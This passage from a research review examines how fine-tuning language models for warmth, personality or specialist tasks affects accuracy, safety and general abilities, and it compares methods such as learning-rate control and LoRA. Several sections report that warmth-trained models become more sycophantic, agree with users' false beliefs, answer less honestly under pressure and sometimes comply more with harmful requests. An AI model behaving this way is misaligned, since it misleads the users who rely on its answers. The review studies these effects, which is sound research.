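MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. On AdvBench, a safety test, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer using only these three benchmarks would have found nothing wrong with four of the five models.

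MMLU covers several medical subjects, but only with multiple-choice questions. In the conversational version of MedQA, a worried relative asks for help and the model has to write a reply. The models probably kept their medical knowledge but used it less reliably in these replies. Giving them the same questions in both formats would test this directly.

The added emotions and false beliefs made the problem larger, but the team could find it without them. Plain questions with free-text answers showed more than half of the increase seen with sad users. A broader set of multiple-choice tests might still have missed the problem.

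### Training towards a cold style

Warm answers were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most informative control was training in the opposite direction. GPT-4o rewrote the warm answers in a concise, emotionally neutral style, and the team trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the new answers. They kept the settings the same, except that GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate to avoid sudden drops in performance. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The resulting cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons.

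Fine-tuning on these conversations is therefore not enough by itself to cause the errors, at least in the three larger models. Factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced while making the answers warmer are also an unlikely cause, because most of them would have carried over into the cold answers.

But comparing warm models with cold ones could exaggerate the harm from warmth, because the cold models' direct style may itself improve accuracy. A model trained on ChatGPT's original answers would have been a fairer baseline.

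### Training without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues ran that comparison on three smaller models. They collected 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used, and trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original / warm answers | Qwen3 8B: original / warm answers | DeepSeek-R1 8B: original / warm answers |
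|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

On the last three tests, which both studies used, the models lost 6.3 points on average when trained on the original answers and 5.9 when trained on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the drop is the mismatch between the ShareGPT conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

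Shi and colleagues' result does not overturn the earlier one, because the experiments differ in important ways. They used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, a format that may hide the effect of warmth. Their separate sycophancy test could not show much either, since the models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases even before training.

Model size may also explain the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and of models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters. Small models may lose accuracy whenever they are trained on such conversations, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the answers are warm. Training the larger models on the original answers would test this.

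Shi and colleagues also built a dataset of 4,803 examples from the training sets of benchmarks similar to their tests. Models trained on warm answers to these examples lost much less. Their scores fell by at most 4 points on GSM8K and 2 on TruthfulQA. But this shows only that a model keeps the abilities its training data exercises.

On this second dataset, warmth seemed to reduce honesty. The team measured whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states at other times. Training on uniformly warm answers lowered the honesty score by 9 to 23 points. Training on answers whose tone varied with the task did better in all three models, and in Qwen3 it raised the score by 20 points. However, some of these answers firmly corrected users, which may have taught honesty directly. With the ShareGPT data, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original answers, so the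 evidence is mixed.

### Warmth and harmful requests

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also weakens safety, although its figures are not uniform. Cheung and Yang gave 300 harmful requests to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often the models complied. The third column shows the result of training on ShareGPT answers rewritten with the same warmth instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

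| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Blunt users, original answers | Blunt users, warm and calming answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 36% | 32% | 27% |

Warmth training raised compliance with harmful requests in two models and lowered it in the other two. Llama already complied with almost every request before the training, so its safety could hardly get worse. The scoring may also understate the harm, because a program counted any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and warm models have other reasons to use such phrases.

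Training on EmpatheticDialogues, an older dataset of emotional conversations, did more damage, raising compliance from 40% to 75% in Qwen and from 60% to 88% in Mistral. But training on ESConv, a similar dataset, lowered compliance in Mistral from 60% to 44%. The effect therefore depends on the particular conversations. The study has no comparison with models trained on neutral conversations.

Cheung and Yang suspect that ordinary warm conversations teach a model to combine warmth with agreement. To break that link, they had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the answers to be warm but calming. As the table shows, models trained on the rewritten conversations complied with fewer harmful requests than those trained on the ordinary warm data. Only Llama's improvement remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On a second safety test, three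 of the models improved and Qwen got worse.

Unlike the ordinary warmth instructions, the instructions for the calming answers also told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary, which may account for some of the improvement. That difference cannot explain the low rates in the fourth column, where the answers were unchanged, but two of those models no longer sounded warmer than before training. The calming version kept the gain in warmth but lost 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU.

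### Training towards personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of one trait. They based the speaking styles on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores.

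The team used LoRA to train Llama 3 70B on these dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning made replies with the desired trait level more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made those replies more probable relative to replies with the opposite level. The table shows the average score over five areas of reasoning and knowledge. The original model scored 54.5.

| Trait | Supervised: high | Supervised: low | DPO: high | DPO: low |
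|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 58.7 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

Supervised training improved the average for every trait at both levels, so no single personality can be responsible for the whole gain. Most of the gain comes from commonsense questions, where scores rose from 53.7 to between 73 and 80. Such a large rise after training on small talk suggests that the original model had trouble with the answer format. TruthfulQA scores fell in all ten cases, from 58.6 to between 50.8 and 56.7, even though the average rose.

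Comparing high and low levels of the same trait is more informative about the effect of personality, because the training was otherwise the same. With supervised training, models high in conscientiousness scored 4 points above those low in it, and models low in neuroticism scored 2.5 points above those high in it. Li and colleagues note that these differences resemble findings about people.

The largest loss came from DPO towards high neuroticism, which cut the mathematics score from 59.8 to 22.1. Much of the drop may come from the model playing the role rather than from lost mathematical ability. The test prompts named the trait and its level, and even without this training, a model told to be neurotic scored only 29.1. Testing the trained model without the trait in its prompt would show how much ability it had lost.

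### Warmth and personality by prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy often fell, but usually by less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tests. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B, both when users stated a wrong belief. Asking for warmth can evidently reduce accuracy without any forgetting, and a developer can undo the loss by removing the prompt.

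The effect also depends on the task. When Shi and colleagues used a similar prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning but improved from 39% to 65% on GSM8K, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to work through the problems. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm only about emotional matters avoided most of the loss.

Recent models can combine warmth with firmness when prompted for both. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt telling models to show proportionate warmth and hold their position under pressure. The prompt cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the models acknowledged users' feelings at least as well as before. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, but the models then often failed to acknowledge users' feelings.

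In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), prompts for high extraversion reliably made models less honest about facts but hardly changed their scores on general knowledge. As with warmth training, a knowledge benchmark would not have shown this drop in honesty.

### Steering activations

Researchers can also change a model's manner by altering its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. Weng, He and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLM*, recorded activations for pairs of prompts such as "You are always prepared? Yes" and "You are always prepared? No". The average difference gives a direction V for conscientiousness. During use, they add a multiple of it to a layer's output x:

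x_new = x + γV

A larger γ strengthens the trait, and setting γ to zero restores the original model exactly.

Steering Llama 2 70B towards conscientiousness raised its scores on eight of eleven reasoning tests and slightly lowered the other three. The largest gain was on a set of 254 multiple-choice mathematics problems, where the score rose from 36.2% to 39.0%, or seven more correct answers.

*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that activates individual neurons associated with a trait. In Llama 3 8B, activating neurons for conscientiousness raised scores on mathematics, commonsense and instruction-following tests by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Activating neurons for neuroticism lowered the commonsense score by 7 points and the mathematics score by 2.4.

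Weng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which the studies of warmth and personality training did not report. When they steered Llama 2 70B along a direction for warmth, its average perplexity on four text collections fell from 10.42 to 10.37. The steering may have been too weak to change much, and the paper is inconsistent about whether adding or reducing warmth helped.

If a model's directions for warmth and compliance were similar, strengthening one would strengthen the other, which could explain why warmth training might make the model more compliant. Cheung and Yang measured the similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine fell from 0.85 before training to 0.03 after either kind of warmth training, yet the two trained versions complied with 56% and 28% of harmful requests.

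## How much models forget when fine-tuned for a task

Developers more often fine-tune a model for a job such as mathematics, programming or medicine than to match human data. They typically use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Published estimates of the resulting loss in general abilities range from no measurable loss to an average of 33 percentage points.

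Models trained on human-derived targets fall within that range. Centaur showed no clear loss, while one of the smaller models trained on the same human choices dropped 25 points in mathematics. Training on human data therefore does not look unusually harmful, although the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

### A 33-point average loss

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the chat models they came from. Eight were public models for mathematics and eight for programming, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal.

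The specialist training raised the mathematics models' average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 11.3% to 56.0%. It raised the programming models' score on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, from 20.1% to 55.5%. But scores on 11 measures of general ability fell by an average of 33.2 points.

| Models | What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
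| Mathematics | Following format rules in mathematics problems (MathIF) | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | Using the right language's word for "answer" (MGSM) | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Programming | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Programming | Writing exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Programming | Answering questions on English texts | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Programming | Answering questions on French texts | 81.0 | 66.2 |
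| Programming | Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Programming | Reasoning about plans | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the language of the query | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognizing that the input is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The nutrition models lost about 75 points on each of their two measures. Without these results, the average loss is 23.7 points. The team trained the nutrition models on 40,000 English meal descriptions for ten epochs. Afterwards, the models replied in English to descriptions in other languages and estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!", despite instructions in the prompt to match the user's language and flag irrelevant input.

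Most of the other measures also test whether a model follows instructions. MGSM contains mathematics problems in ten languages, but this score depends on only one word in the reply, so the 40-point drop is not evidence of worse arithmetic.

The programming models lost an average of 21 points across four tests of reading and planning. These losses are harder to attribute to format, because another language model graded the reading answers, so small deviations in format should have mattered less. One model with 14 billion parameters lost 73.4 points on CoQA. It can still solve programming problems written in English, so it has probably not lost the ability to read. The large drop suggests that it no longer responds to CoQA's questions in the usual way.

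### Lost and gained answers

An average can also hide losses. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions before and after fine-tuning, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 |

A model can score 70% both before and after fine-tuning even though it has lost 80 correct answers and gained 80 others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains do not make up for the losses, because learning about one US president does not replace what the model forgot about another, so they count gains and losses separately.

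Guessing inflates both counts. If a model guesses at random among k options, it will be wrong (k − 1)/k of the time. The number of wrong answers therefore gives an estimate of the number of lucky guesses:

lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

In the example, this is 0.30/3, or 10% of the questions. The 300 wrong answers imply 400 guesses, 100 of them lucky, so the model really knew 600 answers. Some of the lucky guesses will turn into errors in the second test even if the model has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost in this way as

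chance losses = lucky guesses before × (1 − accuracy after)

This gives 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. Subtracting these 30 questions leaves 50 real losses, and the same calculation leaves 50 real gains.

The correction may be too small because it assumes that a lucky guess has the same 30% chance of becoming an error as any other correct answer. If the model still doesn't know the answer and guesses again at random, it will be wrong 75% of the time. If the model knew the same 600 answers before and after, guessing alone would turn about 75 of the 100 lucky guesses into errors and about 75 of the 300 wrong answers into correct ones. Almost all of the apparent forgetting in the example could then be due to chance.

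A real model that doesn't know an answer may still favour the same option each time, which would produce fewer changes than random guessing. Testing an unchanged model twice would show how many answers change by chance. Harmon and colleagues' closest result to such a test is for Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they suspect barely changed in training. After the correction, it had lost 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 10% or more in a model of this quality, but weaker models guess more often.

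### Results for widely used models

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of their totals, corrected for guessing, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | General instructions | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | General instructions | 6.7 | 8.2 |
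| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | Further text prediction on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Further text prediction on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| LIMO 32B | A small set of worked mathematics solutions | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | A large, varied set of reasoning examples | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | A large set of programming solutions | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | A large set of mathematics solutions | 28.8 | 4.2 |

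In half of these cases, the model gained more answers than it lost. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training procedures cause much less forgetting than earlier experiments suggested.

A small overall change can still include large losses in particular subjects. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of its answers and gained 11.4%. In mathematics, it gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%, but in the culture category, it gained 3.9% and lost 25.3%. That category contains only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence of a general loss of cultural knowledge.

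OpenMath2 lost 17.1% of its answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions and gained only 6.9%, although it had been trained on mathematics. This is probably because it often failed to give its answers in the required form, not because it forgot that much mathematics. Harmon and colleagues saw this problem in the Nemotron models, which sometimes gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code.

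The prompt also affects how much a model seems to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 Coder models' losses looked large with a plain instruction but were much smaller when the prompt included a few solved examples to show the format. The models had kept much of the knowledge but did not always use it when asked directly. A developer whose users ask direct questions would still see the larger loss.

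### The same models on two kinds of test

Four of the mathematics models that Tang and colleagues tested also appear in Harmon and colleagues' study. In the last column below, an answer counts only if it is mathematically correct and in the requested format.

| Model | Multiple-choice answers lost / gained | Correct and in the right format, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% / 9.7% | 17.4% → 13.6% |
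| s1.1 32B | 3.9% / 6.2% | 31.9% → 17.6% |
| LIMO 32B | 2.6% / 6.2% | 31.9% → 22.9% |
| OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% / 5.3% | 31.9% → 20.2% |

All four models improved overall on the multiple-choice tests but got worse on the combined measure. The eight mathematics models in Tang and colleagues' study solved 65.0% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning, up from 40.6%, so mathematics did not cause the decline. However, they followed format instructions less often. For example, one model found the right remainder for a polynomial but wrote a capital R, although the user had asked for lowercase letters only.

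The choice of test therefore explains much of the gap between the 33-point average and the smaller estimates. Tang and colleagues mostly tested how well models follow instructions, an ability these models lost, while Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, which the models largely kept.

### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations, such as working out a patient's risk score from a short note. They used learning rates of 0.000001 and 0.000005 and tested general ability with IFEval, GSM8K and a set of short programming tasks, all scored as percentages.

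| Model | Medical score: low rate / high rate | General score: low rate / high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 / 57.8 | 78.4 / 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 / 55.1 | 67.3 / 26.6 |

On average, the higher rate raised the medical score by only 2.4 points and lowered the general score by 31. That drop is almost as large as the average loss in Tang and colleagues' study, and it came from changing one setting.

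Lin and colleagues point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting used learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition models at 0.00001, ten times Lin and colleagues' lower rate. This rate may have contributed to the 75-point losses, but Tang and colleagues did not try a lower one.

Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage, under certain assumptions. If training improves the prediction of the specialist text by an amount D, with steps of size s, then

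rise in average surprisal on general text ≤ aD + bD²s

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and data. For the same specialist improvement, smaller steps lower the limit, but the term aD remains no matter how small the steps are. This is consistent with the experiments, where low learning rates did not prevent every loss. The formula limits only surprisal, the quantity behind perplexity, so it does not guarantee that task scores will stay high.

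### Data, model size and training method

The type of training data affects how much a model forgets, but training on a narrow subject does not always cause severe forgetting. LIMO was trained on a small set of mathematics solutions and forgot little. Harmon and colleagues suspect that varied examples reduced forgetting in the OpenThinker models and that narrow programming data increased it in the Nemotron models, though these models also differ in other ways.

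The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Among the s1.1 models, which were all trained on similar reasoning examples, the share of lost answers fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. The share of gained answers also fell, so larger models may simply change fewer answers, perhaps because fewer of their answers are guesses.

Results for the LIMO data also suggest that size helps. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after training on LIMO. The declines ranged from 0.1% in business to 12% in engineering. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a smaller relative of the model behind LIMO 32B, declined by 9.8% in engineering. LIMO 32B lost 2.3% of its answers in science and technology and gained 7.2%. However, the tests differ, and the training settings may too.

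Model size had no clear effect on forgetting in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026). Fine-tuning models of three sizes with a method called Low-SFT on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems, raised their specialist scores to at least 93%, while their general scores fell by 7.8, 7.5 and 8.2 points.

Some experiments find no measurable loss. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports on 30 fine-tuned versions of a model that handles both text and images. After a correction for guessing, none scored outside the original model's margin of error on any of three benchmarks. But the full MMLU test had only 1,425 questions. At a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points either way, or 3.5 after the correction, so the test could have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points.

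Supervised fine-tuning may also do more damage than other methods. Tang and colleagues found that the average IFEval score of 11 models fell by only 0.2 points after further training with reinforcement learning. But the starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and scored only 37% or 59% on IFEval, so some of the damage may have happened earlier.

### CapTrack

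A wider set of tests makes it less likely that a loss goes unnoticed. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the measurements into three groups:

- "Can" covers what a model is able to do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages.
- "Will" covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers an unclear request, how much it includes and how long its replies are.
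- "How" covers the way it carries out a task, including following instructions, using tools and keeping track of a conversation.

Seven chat models with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters were tested before and after training on legal or medical data. Supervised fine-tuning made one pass through 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field.

An 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on legal data performed 16.4% worse across languages, but improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval. A developer using only those two tests would have missed the decline. Similarly, models trained to be warmer made more errors in conversation, but most models' MMLU scores changed little.

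Across all the tests, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning. In a comparison with matched training conditions, they fell by only 2.7% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. These are relative changes (a drop from 50% to 45% counts as 10%), so they cannot be compared directly with Tang and colleagues' percentage points.

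The losses varied greatly between model families. The next table gives the average change after supervised fine-tuning on legal data.

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of relevant information | Will | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | Will | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | Will | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
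| Following instructions | How | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of losses in mathematics and programming, while Qwen stayed stable. Larger models did not consistently lose more or less than smaller ones.

Thede and colleagues still found losses when they replaced the legal material with general training data, so the legal material was not the only cause. Some abilities held up better with the general data and others worse, with no overall advantage.

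Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change in the "will" group is a loss. A lawyer may prefer a short reply without bullet points, and a model trained on short examples produces the kind of reply its training rewarded. The drop in coverage is more worrying because the shorter replies left out relevant information. An overall average that counts a missing table the same as a missing fact can make harmless changes look like forgetting.

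### When perplexity and task scores disagree

Most of these studies measured task scores instead of perplexity. Measuring perplexity requires no questions or grading, but the result depends on the text. The base model in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* had a perplexity of 14.2 on an English text and 35.7 on one in Klingon, the *Star Trek* language. Fine-tuning usually lowers perplexity on text similar to the training data and can raise it on other text, so the same model may appear better or worse depending on the text used to test it.

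Perplexity also gives every token equal weight, even though success on a task may depend on only a few. In Lin and colleagues' medical data, the models already gave most tokens of the correct solutions a probability close to 1, yet they often got the final answer wrong. The difficult tokens included those for specialist facts, such as the factor for converting a drug dose.

Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the result depends on one of them, a conversion factor. If fine-tuning cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, its surprisal rises by 3.2 bits. Averaged over the solution, this is 0.016 bits per token, which raises perplexity by only 1%, but the model will usually get the answer wrong. If every token instead became 10% less probable, perplexity would rise by 11%, and the model might still choose the same tokens and reach the right answer.

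Perplexity and task scores are more likely to agree when fine-tuning has damaged the model broadly, because a model that has become bad at predicting ordinary sentences will probably also fail many tasks. Perplexity is most useful for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version whose task is still to predict text, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

Chat models are trained to reply well to users rather than to assign accurate probabilities to newspaper text. Instruction tuning doubled LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity on such text, but that does not make it a worse assistant. The format of the text can also affect perplexity, because a chat model has learned to write after markers that separate the user's messages from its own, which newspaper articles don't contain.

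Training for good replies can also make a model settle on one of several equally good wordings. Suppose half of all writers begin an answer with "Yes" and half with "Certainly". A base model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 at that point. If a chat model gives "Yes" 0.98 and "Certainly" 0.02, its average surprisal is

−½ · log₂ 0.98 − ½ · log₂ 0.02 = 2.84 bits

Its perplexity is 7.1, more than three times as high, although its answers are just as good.

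A base model's perplexity doesn't reliably predict how good a chat model it will become. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces perplexity. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the pretraining rate had stayed constant.

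## Ways of limiting the loss

In Lin and colleagues' medical experiment, a lower learning rate greatly reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the medical task. Other methods restrict how the weights can change, penalise changes in the model's output, mix old text into the training data or repair the model afterwards. Nearly all of them reduce forgetting in the papers that introduced them. But a model that learns less of the new task usually forgets less too, so a fair test has to measure both forgetting and performance on the new task.

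### Learning less or forgetting less

Suppose a model scores 40 on a new task and 80 on general tests before fine-tuning. The table shows invented results for standard fine-tuning at four learning rates and for two new methods.

| Invented run | New task | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, very low rate | 60 | 78 |
| Standard, low rate | 70 | 74 |
| Standard, high rate | 75 | 62 |
| Standard, very high rate | 73 | 55 |
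| Method A | 69 | 73 |
| Method B | 75 | 73 |

The first three runs form the Pareto frontier of standard fine-tuning, the set of results where one score cannot rise without the other falling. The fourth run is not on the frontier because the high rate gives better results on both tests.

Many papers compare a new method with the standard run that learned the most, which here is the one at the high learning rate. Compared with that run, Method A keeps 11 more points of general ability but scores 6 points lower on the new task. The standard run at the low learning rate beats Method A on both tests, so Method A's apparent advantage comes only from training less. Method B improves the trade-off, because it matches the best new-task score and keeps 11 more points of general ability, which no standard run does.

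Real frontiers are noisier because they consist of each method's best results, and a method tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky run. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and similar methods. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method, and only nine clearly trained both the new method and its main rival more than once.

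### Smaller learning rates

A low learning rate can reduce the loss of general abilities, and not only by slowing the training down. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on conversations at a range of learning rates. Among models that fitted the conversations equally well, those trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities.

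The team traced this to the model's internal representations rotating away from those of the base model. Within a single update, doubling the step size roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the improvement in fit. Many small steps can therefore reach the same fit with less rotation than a few large ones.

Lowering the learning rate can reduce forgetting, but training then takes more computing time. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish. Halving an already low learning rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same fit. Below a certain rate, further reductions no longer reduced forgetting.

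Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during training instead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one training step raises the model's average surprisal on old data by at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the model. When the steps are small, the first term dominates, so forgetting per step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss. The proof relies on the surprisal of old text changing at most in proportion to how far the weights move, and on the gradient never being larger than a constant times √L.

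FINCH sets the learning rate η to κ/√L, where L is the loss and κ is a number the developer chooses, so η√L stays constant. If the loss falls from 4 nats to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, from κ/2 to 2κ. The rate is therefore low early in training, when the loss on the new material is highest, and rises as the loss falls.

In one test, the models learned facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows each model's accuracy on questions about these authors, followed by its average change in percentage points on four general benchmarks. The weight penalty pulls the weights towards their original values.

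| Method | Qwen3 4B: new facts / general change | Llama 3 8B: new facts / general change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| Weight penalty | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

Across both models and three tasks, FINCH cut the average general loss from 10.3 points to less than 1. It protected some qualities less well, such as calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On Qwen3 4B, standard fine-tuning worsened calibration by 14.7 points and FINCH by 9.1.

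The results are stronger than the theory behind them. Prashant and colleagues proved the bound for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the differences in gradient size that the proof depends on. They also chose the version of each rival method with the best new-task score, which favours aggressive settings.

The choice of learning rate and batch size can affect how much general ability a model loses during fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares two combinations of these settings for teaching Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools. The gentler combination kept 9.27 points more general ability and scored only 1.03 points lower on the tool test, a difference of one question out of 97.

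The gentler run also used smaller batches, so it made more updates in the same two passes through the data. Too few updates may be why the model trained at the small fixed rate learned so little in the test of FINCH. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of the new-task gain and the change in general ability. By this rule, the better standard run in the invented table is the one at the low rate, whose two scores total 144, compared with 137 at the high rate.

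### LoRA

LoRA's low rank limits how training can change the model. Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics examples in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After training on the programming examples, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64.

But that LoRA model learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. Only LoRA at rank 256, far above the usual range, matched full fine-tuning on programming while forgetting less. In mathematics, LoRA at this rank forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

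Biderman and colleagues had tuned each method's learning rate for the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, instead compared the methods over a range of rates, on GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they compared the methods only at the rate where each learned the new task best, LoRA again seemed to forget less. Full fine-tuning had this advantage only when it used the same optimizer as in pretraining, and switching to another increased forgetting.

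Other comparisons point in different directions:

- *Equal learning, equal forgetting.* In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), full fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to 549 questions from four datasets, and the model forgot 703. With LoRA it learned 551 and forgot 705.
- *Less forgetting, but a worse model.* *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes BERT models that learned several tasks in a row. Forgetting averaged 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, yet the LoRA models ended with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, because they had learned less along the way.
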